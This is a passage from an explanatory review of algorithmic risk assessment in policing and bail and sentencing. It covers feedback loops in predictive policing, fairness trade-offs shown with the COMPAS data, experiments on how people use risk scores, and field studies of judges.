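If the crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. When patrols are evenly split, about 52% of new balls are black. This slightly raises the share of black balls, so more patrols go to B and the black share of new balls rises again. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B, although A has nearly as much crime.

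With rates this close and an even start, police would have to record billions of incidents before nine in ten patrols went to B. This happens faster when crime rates differ more or when the software gives old incidents less weight, as commercial products do.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier simulated one such product, PredPol, with data from Oakland, California. Ensign and colleagues describe their work and reuse the data. PredPol models crime like earthquakes, so an incident raises the predicted rate in its area and the effect fades over time. It uses no information about race or income. Lum and Isaac used public health surveys to estimate where people used drugs, then had the software send simulated officers to look for drug crime. It repeatedly sent them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

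Oakland's police records were a misleading starting point. They held 609 incidents for the busiest area and seven for another area that the researchers picked at random, a ratio of 87 to one, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest area. Patrols sent in proportion to drug use would have gone to the busiest area 61% of the time, but in the urn simulation nearly all of them went there.

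Residents' own crime reports reduce the problem because they do not depend on where officers go. When reported and discovered incidents count equally, the urn formula gives the busiest area about 66% of patrols instead of 61%. This result assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. In simulations of PredPol itself, the feedback persisted even with a large number of reports.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair that discards some correct records. If officers go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the police would discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates instead of the patrol schedule. A force can do this without changing the software. But the repair depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it may fail if they treat the same conduct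 as a crime in one area and ignore it in another. All of this evidence comes from models and simulations, so it shows that feedback can happen but not how far any real force's patrols have drifted.

Sometimes the original records are the product of illegal conduct. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigations, settlements or court orders over unlawful or biased policing. A false arrest can leave a properly formatted record with the right name, date and charge, so an auditor checking for typing errors or missing fields would pass it.

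Tools that score individuals can create feedback too. The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List was meant to predict who would become a victim or an offender in gun violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects, and that an evaluation found it predicted arrest, not involvement in gun violence. If police look for people because of their scores, the resulting arrests make the scores seem accurate.

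### Why error rates differ even with perfect data

Suppose now that all these problems are gone and researchers can observe every offence. A conflict between two ideas of fairness remains whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Four quantities describe how an instrument that flags people as high risk performs in a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the instrument flags.
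- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the instrument flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the instrument correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, the number of wrong flags equals the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

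FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending, and the instrument works equally well in both by the measures a judge might care about. In each group, it flags 70% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
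| Flagged and reoffend | 1,050 | 630 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 700 | 420 |
| Do not reoffend in total | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though every record is correct and the instrument does not use group membership. The first group has more reoffenders, so it gets more flags, and 40% of flags are wrong in either group. The first group therefore has more wrong flags, spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

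An agency could equalise the false positive rates, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If it lowered the first group's rate to 20% and kept 60% of flags correct, the instrument would flag only 30% of that group's reoffenders instead of 70%. If it instead required a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, a flag would be correct 78% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. A judge would then have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

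The formula concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. They can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

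The proof applies to scores produced by any method, so a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict. Human review cannot remove the conflict, though it can change which people the errors affect.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both sides of the best-known argument about risk scores relied on correct arithmetic. In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, where judges saw them when deciding on pretrial release. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and checked whether defendants were arrested again over the next two years.

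Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had not flagged 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe (now Equivant), which made COMPAS, responded that flagged defendants were about equally likely to be rearrested whether they were Black or white. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica replied that this comparison took the viewpoint of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to the people it had wrongly marked as future criminals.

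The formula shows how both could be right. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Changing only the base rate for Black defendants to 39% lowers their false positive rate from 45% to about 27%. Given how often the tool's flags were right and what share of reoffenders it caught, most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in recorded base rates.

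When base rates differ, some gap is mathematically unavoidable, but that does not settle whether this gap was acceptable or whether everything behind it is a good reason to detain someone. Chouldechova calculated that adding six months to the sentence of everyone with a flag would make Black defendants who would not be rearrested serve on average about 1.3 months more than white defendants who would not be rearrested. She also compared defendants with no new arrest who were similar in age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge, and found that the odds of a flag were still 1.72 times as high for the Black defendants.

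The argument about fairness also drew attention away from COMPAS's modest accuracy. ProPublica found that when one of two defendants was rearrested sooner, the tool's three risk categories ranked the pair correctly 63.6% of the time, with almost no difference between Black and white defendants. Northpointe's own study reported 68%. Both figures are below the 70% that the company described as satisfactory. Only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as at risk of violent crime were later arrested for one.

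ProPublica collected arrests up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they were scored by 1 April 2014. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters correctly removed people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept 998 who did. Keeping them made the sample unrepresentative, even if every record was accurate.

| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
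|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years, all defendants | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| New arrest, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| New arrest, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Flags that were right, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Flags that were right, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The false positive rates stay the same because they count only people without a new arrest, and the mistake did not affect those people. ProPublica's central finding therefore survives. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the gap between the shares of correct flags grows from about four percentage points to six. (An error that ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concedes, in the time intervals for four of 10,985 defendants, did not affect the results.)

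The mistake went unreported for three years in what Barenstein calls perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Northpointe used the same files to dispute ProPublica's analysis and did not notice it. Someone eventually found the error because the data were public, which is an argument for publishing the data behind a risk tool. The data that Northpointe used to build COMPAS are still private.

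### Better labels and fairness constraints

The base rates in this dispute are arrest rates, so label bias can produce the fairness conflict. In the earlier example, two groups both reoffend at 20%, but the arrest records show 10% and 5%. Anyone who applies the formula to those records will conclude that unequal false positive rates are unavoidable. With the true outcomes, the base rates would be equal and the conflict would not arise. Chouldechova acknowledges that tests of fairness may mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

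Developers could choose a better label, such as arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion than with drug possession, or convictions, which require more proof. But violent rearrests are rarer, so developers have fewer cases to learn from, and COMPAS's 20% success rate suggests they are difficult to predict. Convictions depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts as well as on what the defendant did.

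Missed court dates are a more promising outcome in this respect, because the court records whether a released defendant appears, regardless of where the police patrol. The label still needs care, since the hearing Paul missed while in jail would count as a failure to appear. Using missed court dates also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, and a judge worried about violence will want to know about more than attendance.

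Another common suggestion is to retrain the tool on recent data, which helps when conditions have changed, for instance after a court introduces text-message reminders that reduce missed hearings. Retraining does not help with label bias if police still arrest people in the same way, and it can strengthen a feedback loop if the tool's own output influenced the new arrests.

Developers can also force a tool to treat groups more equally, for example by requiring it to flag the same share of each. Critics such as Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that such constraints sacrifice some public safety because the tool misses more people who go on to offend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that critics overstate this loss. They trained several models on the Broward County data, ranging from one that maximised accuracy to one that flagged Black defendants and others at almost the same rate. The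 most equal model was 31% less accurate for Black defendants and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else, largely because it stopped flagging Black defendants whom the standard model classified as high risk.

They argue that this loss of accuracy should not worry policymakers much, because accuracy was measured against a biased record. If arrests exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose, a model that is worse at predicting arrests may be just as good or better at predicting offending.

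Whether that is so depends on how many people in each group actually reoffend, which arrest records do not show. In another pair of groups, 20% and 10% of people might reoffend, with police arresting half of the offenders in both. The arrest records would again show 10% and 5%, as they did for the two groups that behaved alike. Forcing equal flags, which would correct an error for the earlier pair, would introduce one for this pair. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai support their view with evidence of racial bias in arrests, which makes some correction reasonable. But that evidence does not show how large the correction should be, and they did not measure accuracy against actual offending because no such data exist.

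They also report that ordinary models amplify bias. They compared favourable outcomes for Black defendants with those for everyone else, using a ratio in which 1 means equality. The ratio was 0.48 in the data and 0.38 in the predictions of a model trained on that data. This is weaker evidence about COMPAS than it may seem, because ProPublica's files contain scores that COMPAS had already produced, not the data from which Northpointe built it.

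Emily Black and colleagues argue that developers can almost always find several models with the same overall accuracy, some of which will treat groups more equally than others. The fairness formula limits what any model can achieve, but an agency cannot assume that the product it bought is already at that limit. The agency can ask the vendor to search for a less discriminatory model before it accepts any trade-off.

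### What better data can fix

Better data can fix many errors. Unique identification numbers would prevent most of the mismatches that ProPublica found between scores and criminal records. Access to jail records from other states would have corrected Paul's score before his hearing. Validation can show whether a tool developed elsewhere suits the local population, and Partnership on AI recommends a separate validation for each place, purpose and predicted outcome. A tool that predicts arrests accurately when used before trial may be much less accurate when used after conviction.

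Better data can also show that the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups. In Broward County, 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it. An analyst with data on a few thousand outcomes can measure such a difference and adjust the scores.

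More informative data would ease the fairness conflict. If 90% of flags were right instead of 60%, and the instrument still caught 70% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in the example would fall from 47% and 20% to about 8% and 3%. The first group's rate would still be more than twice as high, but the difference would harm far fewer people. Current tools' flags are right much less often than that. In Barenstein's corrected data, only 52% of the defendants whom COMPAS flagged had a new arrest.

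## Laboratory experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

Even with clean data, many high-risk flags are wrong, so much depends on whether the person reading a score can tell if it is accurate. This is hard to learn from court records because judges who receive scores also differ from other judges in their laws, caseloads and attitudes to detention. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing short descriptions of real defendants, called vignettes, and randomly choosing which participants also see a score. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the score caused the difference. Researchers recruit most participants from the general public through websites for small paid tasks.

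### Do people predict better with a score?

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) showed each of 554 Americans descriptions of 25 felony defendants. Courts had released all these defendants before trial, so Green and Chen knew which had missed court or had a new arrest. Participants estimated the risk of either outcome, in steps of ten percentage points, from the defendant's age, race, gender, type of offence and record. About half also saw the score of a model Green and Chen had built to resemble court tools. The model had an AUC of 0.67 and used the same facts, apart from race and gender.

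Each estimate earned a reward, known as a Brier score:

reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or had a new arrest, and 0 if not. An estimate of 50% scores 0.75 either way. An estimate of 0% scores 1 if the outcome is 0, and scores nothing if the outcome is 1. Participants received a bonus proportional to their score, so their expected bonus was highest when they stated the risk they believed.

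Unaided participants earned an average of 0.756 and those who saw the score earned 0.786, but relying on the score alone would have earned 0.807. With a 50% threshold for a flag, the false positive rates were 17.7% for unaided participants, 14.8% for those who saw the score and 10.1% for the score alone. The score helped participants, but they lost part of the benefit by departing from it. Over their 25 cases, 23.7% of those who saw the score did better than it and 64.1% did worse.

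Participants could not tell how well they were doing. They predicted worse the more confident they were, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their own 25 cases. This reflects less badly on them because nobody told them what the defendants had gone on to do, but a judge at a hearing doesn't know that either.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested several ways of presenting a score. In the pretrial part of the experiment, 1,156 participants each judged 40 defendants from a pool of 300, of whom 32.3% missed court or had a new arrest. The table gives the main averages and one benchmark calculated from that percentage.

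| Who or what made the estimate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.750 |
| Participants with the score | 0.774 |
| Participants who made their own estimate, then saw the score and could revise | 0.782 |
| Participants with the score who learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 |
| The score alone | 0.803 |
| Benchmark: 30% for every defendant | 0.781 |

A person who knew only that about a third of these defendants would get into trouble could have answered 30% for every defendant, easily outperforming the unaided participants and matching the best group. Scores may therefore help laypeople partly by showing them how common trouble is, and a court could give its judges that information without scoring anyone. Giving every defendant the same estimate, however, doesn't help in choosing between them.

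### Are laypeople as good as COMPAS?

A well-known experiment seems to contradict these results. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked online participants to predict reoffending by Broward County defendants from short descriptions, and concluded that they did about as well as COMPAS. Much of that parity came from combining participants' answers into group predictions, and Green and Chen point out that individuals did worse. Individual performance is the more relevant comparison because a defendant normally faces one judge.

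The other reason is that Dressel and Farid told participants after every answer whether the defendant had reoffended, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback. Lin and colleagues, in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, then varied the conditions. People fell further behind the algorithms when they received no immediate feedback, and when both they and the algorithms had more information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think participants in the original experiment probably did well because of its design.

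Yet in Green and Chen's second experiment, feedback removed nearly all of the score's benefit. The type of prediction may explain the difference. Dressel and Farid asked for a yes or no, and people can learn from outcomes how often to say yes. Green and Chen asked for percentages. After the first case, their participants matched the score less often and moved towards 0% and 100%, apparently because the outcomes they saw were all or nothing. Treating a 30% risk as 0% doesn't change the answer on a yes-or-no test, but it lowers the expected Brier score, where higher is better, from 0.79 to 0.70. A court that wants to train judges with past outcomes would do better to show them how often groups of defendants returned than to show them one defendant at a time.

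### How often people change their answer

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured how much advice influenced each participant. The 103 participants, mostly former jurors, read 50 cases from Broward County and said whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Then they saw a computer's prediction, with a note that it was right 68% of the time, and could answer again.

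Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%) after receiving the computer's advice. The advice had more influence than this overall rate reflects, because participants had already agreed with the computer in 71.7% of cases and had no reason to change. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the computer's answer 340 times (23%). The other 50 changes were away from advice they had initially agreed with. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the computer's 68%.

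In *Disparate Interactions*, by contrast, people's estimates moved on average about 61% of the way from unaided participants' estimates to the score. A yes-or-no answer hides small changes, since someone who goes from 70% to 55% still says yes. Participants in the Broward County experiment had also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and they knew how often the advice was wrong. People in both experiments seem not to have followed the advice blindly, and they would have predicted better by following it more.

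Other experiments do find automation bias. Green and Chen cite research in which people trusted algorithms that experimenters described as accurate but that produced random output. People can therefore rely too little on a sound score and too much on a worthless one if they cannot tell them apart.

### The defendant's race

Green and Chen measured a score's influence as the share of the distance between the unaided estimate and the score that people moved when they saw it. If unaided participants put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and participants who see it put the risk at 42%, its influence is 0.6. Scores lower than the unaided estimate had about the same influence for Black and white defendants, but higher scores had an influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The gap was small in percentage points, as these higher scores raised estimates by about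 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants.

Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants than for white defendants (30% of the time versus 22%) and below it less often (29% versus 37%). Race no longer predicted these departures once Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' records. Participants were adding risk for earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which the score had already counted, and the Black defendants had more of them on average. This double counting magnifies any label bias in the score.

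The score still reduced errors for both groups, achieving about the same share of the possible reduction for each. But participants who saw it had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. An audit of the formula alone would miss any part of that gap that users add.

### From predicting to deciding

Judges must estimate a defendant's risk and weigh it against the defendant's liberty, family and chance to prepare a defence. A risk score could change a judge's estimate of the risk or how much weight the judge gives it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes an experiment with 2,140 participants designed to separate these two effects.

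In the half about pretrial detention, most participants decided whether to release or detain 30 defendants. The others estimated the risk of 40 defendants from the same pool. Some people in each group saw a score. Green and Chen used the second group's average estimates as a stand-in for the first group's beliefs about risk. They did not ask the deciders directly because that would have prompted even those without a score to think about risk, which would have spoiled the comparison with those who saw one.

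Seeing the score changed how much weight participants gave to risk, as well as their estimates of it. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. But in simulations based on these results, the change in weight alone widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points, because it lowered the rate more for white defendants. Participants didn't seem to notice the change, since those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

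Whether this is a fault depends on the law's purpose. A legislature that adopts a risk tool to release low-risk people might welcome it. Green and Chen object that no legislature chose the new balance, and that it would be hard to spot in practice.

In the other half of the experiment, on government loans for home improvements, the score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Participants still rejected about as many applicants as before, because they had become more cautious at every level of risk. Since the same kind of score had different effects in the two settings, its effect at a parole hearing would be hard to predict from these results.

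Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* presents to practitioners a related experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan. In it, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions about a poorer or a richer defendant, with or without a risk assessment. According to Green and Chen, the assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate the poorer defendant and less likely to incarcerate the richer one. Because these effects were in opposite directions, the overall incarceration rate alone might not have revealed either.

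One possible reason is that judges see poverty as reducing a defendant's blame but increasing the risk of reoffending. The comparison cannot settle this, because it does not separate a change in judges' estimates of risk from a change in the weight they give it. But the comparison does make it harder to dismiss the lay experiments on the ground that professionals would know better. It also matters for tools such as OxRec. OxRec already uses income, so a judge who reacted this way would count a defendant's poverty twice.

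### Checking face matches

People who check a face match might do better because they can look at the evidence themselves. David White and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using software that screens passport applications for fraud. It returns a list of candidates, and the reviewer must pick out the applicant or decide that nobody on the list matches.

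Untrained participants got more than half of the lists wrong for adults, and more than 60% for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The examiners had more training and experience, and employers may have picked them for their talent, so the experiment does not show how much of their lead came from training. It does show that routine use of the software is not enough to make someone a competent reviewer, which matters when deciding who qualifies under the AI Act's two-person rule.

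The software's decision also affects what reviewers conclude. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of photographs were to show the same person. Some pairs carried the label "same" or "different", which the experimenters said was an earlier decision by a computer or a person. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the answer scale. They did not change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "same" label led volunteers to accept less similar faces as a match.

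Any reviewer who has seen a "same" label, including a second reviewer, will therefore confirm more true matches and more false ones. The effect was as strong when volunteers thought a person had made the earlier decision, so "automation bias" may be too specific a term. A natural precaution would be to hide the software's decision and ranking until the reviewer has reached a view.

### Attempts to improve the reviewer

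For risk scores, the remedy with the best results so far is to have people make their own estimate before they see the score. In Green and Chen's second experiment, participants who did this performed better on average than any other group, both in judging defendants and in a parallel test on loans. Part of the gain came before they saw the score for each case. Their first estimates had an average performance of 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score, and improved over the 40 cases, which suggests that they learned from the earlier scores.

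Making their own estimate first also narrowed the racial gaps in how participants used the score. With an ordinary score, participants' final estimates exceeded it by an average of 2.3 percentage points more for Black defendants than for white ones. When participants made their own estimate first, the difference was 0.6 points. The racial gap in the score's influence also shrank, from 0.38 to 0.07, but this comparison is less reliable because Green and Chen used different baselines to measure influence. They used each participant's own first estimate in the group that estimated first, and other people's average estimate in the other group.

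The method improved accuracy by only 0.008 over showing the score alone, and it may make people reluctant to change their answers. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment also answered first, and they kept their answer in most of the cases where the computer disagreed. A judge who has written down "detain" might be just as reluctant to change that decision.

One group of participants received an explanation of the score, showing which facts had notably raised or lowered it. They predicted no better than people who saw the score alone, and they relied on it less in the cases where it was more accurate. In the loans test, the group with explanations was the only one that relied more on the score when it was more accurate, so explanations may help in some settings. This evidence concerns officials who use the score, but defendants have other uses for an explanation, such as finding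 a wrong entry in a file.

Filling in the score as the default answer, which participants could then change, made no significant difference compared with showing it.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether financial incentives change how people respond to algorithmic advice. Paying participants for correct predictions did not. Participants changed their answers more often only when they earned something for agreeing with the algorithm, and accuracy reached 64.5% in the version that heavily penalized them for wrongly departing from its advice. Each group had only 20 people. A court could hardly pay judges to agree with an algorithm and still describe their review as independent.

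*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a more ambitious approach, showing people the score only when they needed it. In the experiment, 1,096 participants each assessed 50 defendants, making their own estimate first. A second model then predicted whether the score would be closer to the truth than the participant's estimate, and showed it only in those cases. Selective advice led to better predictions than giving advice every time. But this approach reverses the legal arrangement, in which a person checks the software, because the software determines when the person needs correcting. It would also have to work for judges who have information that the software lacks.

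### How far the results carry over to courts

Random assignment lets these experiments establish cause, but researchers disagree about whether judges would respond in the same way. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that online workers are not representative of experts and make only predictions, not decisions, although their accuracy could serve as a benchmark for experts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately chose laypeople because judges differ in their experience with scores and in their local norms, which would complicate the comparison. Green and Chen add that judges show many of the same biases as laypeople, and that participants in earlier lay experiments behaved much like judges who use risk scores in practice.

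The experiments differ from court work more in their tasks than in their participants. Green and Chen's participants took 19 minutes on average to complete a tutorial, two surveys and 30 or 40 defendants, which leaves less than 40 seconds for each defendant, though real pretrial hearings also often last only a few minutes. Every vignette listed the same few relevant facts in the same order. Judges get police reports and victims' statements and see the defendant in person, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that removing such distractions probably makes human prediction look better than it is.

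The vignettes also leave out information that might help a reviewer, such as the jail record that explains Paul's missed hearing. Participants could beat the formula only by weighing a handful of facts better than a model fitted to thousands of cases, which was unlikely. A fair test of human review would include such records in some of the files. The face-matching experiments come closer to a fair test because the reviewer can see the error.

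The outcomes against which researchers marked the predictions came from court data, so selective labels and label bias affect these experiments too.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues imitated one feature of what a judge stands to lose, though no experiment reproduces all of it. They fined some participants 50 pence each time they failed to predict reoffending and 10 pence each time they wrongly predicted it. Before seeing any advice, these participants were 10.9 percentage points more likely than the others to predict reoffending, and the advice changed their predictions no more than it changed the others'. Elected judges face a similar imbalance if voters would blame them for a released defendant's next crime, which may be one reason American judges so often override recommendations to release.

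## Field studies and a randomised trial of judges who receive risk scores

A risk score may affect a judge in court differently from a participant in a laboratory experiment. Most researchers who study the effect on judges compare decisions before and after a state adopted a risk tool, or compare judges who hear similar cases. The first randomised trial began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017.

### Kentucky and Virginia

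A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied the change using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges' bail decisions changed considerably at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed hearings and pretrial crime rose with it. Over the following years, judges gradually returned to their old habits.

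In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright examined who benefited from the new default. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also adopted the default more readily, which widened the racial gap across the state. The disparity therefore arose partly when judges reviewed the recommendation. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. Both findings can hold because Albright studied the first bail decision, and some defendants who have to post bail pay it and are released.

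Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores then received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the scores' influence also declined over time. Age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, and being Black was associated with longer ones.

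Judges were more lenient toward young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may know the risk and still think that a teenager deserves less blame. The sentence may then be consistent with the purposes of sentencing, even though it is a mistake when measured against the formula.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed all of the tool's recommendations to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher, which is close to the trade-off the legislature wanted. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning them that the score did not capture, reoffending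 would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

### Simulated bail decisions in New York

Bail is easier to study than sentencing because the judge has a narrower task. New York law directed judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, not how much punishment the person deserved. Jon Kleinberg, with a different team from the one that proved the fairness result, studied New York bail cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). The team trained a model much more complex than the PSA. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

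The records do not show what detained defendants would have done if released, which is known as the problem of selective labels. The team avoided much of this problem because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because of the random assignment, the two sets of defendants are alike. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose behaviour is on record, and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if they had been detained. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, selecting by the model's predictions worked better than the strict judge's decisions. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the team tested a range of assumptions.

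In these simulations, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without a rise in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. The model could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The comparison also showed that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk, rather than only from the riskiest defendants. Judges gave the current charge too much weight, so they tended to release high-risk people whose latest charge was minor and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it applied their usual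 rules without their day-to-day inconsistency.

Both percentages are the most favourable results of a simulation in which the model decides every case. No judge received the model's advice, and Kentucky's experience suggests that many would not have followed it.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) re-analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Having an algorithm decide the cases in which judges made such mistakes gave better results than human decisions alone. Whether it was better to have the algorithm decide every case depended on how one weighs needless detention against misconduct. The New York data therefore support correcting particular judges in particular kinds of cases more strongly than replacing judges altogether.

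### Judges whose overrides beat the algorithm

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Courts again assigned the cases at random, which let the researchers compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. In the 2023 version of their *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Most of the 90% did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random.

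To find out why, the researchers collected facts from case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, adding these facts to a model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. The successful judges were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose case had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct.

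The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was small, and the explanation for its success is tentative. Still, the study is the best field evidence that a reviewer can improve on a formula. Both groups of judges had access to facts beyond the score, but only the successful group picked out the ones that mattered. A defendant like Paul cannot choose which group his judge comes from, and a court cannot identify the successful judges unless it tracks the results of overrides.

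### How the Dane County trial worked

All of these studies depend on assumptions about how judges and cases differ. Dane County, which includes the city of Madison, avoided many of them by using case numbers to determine when a score was shown. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the PSA for eligible people in custody before their first hearing. They printed a report with the scores, a recommendation and the record behind them if the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld it if the digit was odd. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

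A court commissioner, whom the papers on the trial call the judge, then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is in practice a promise to return to court with no money down. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, note that Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was too burdensome to use, so commissioners who did not want to release someone quickly set cash bail instead. But some people paid and went home, and some with signature bonds stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. So a false positive in this trial means that a commissioner required cash needlessly, which may or may not have led to time in jail.

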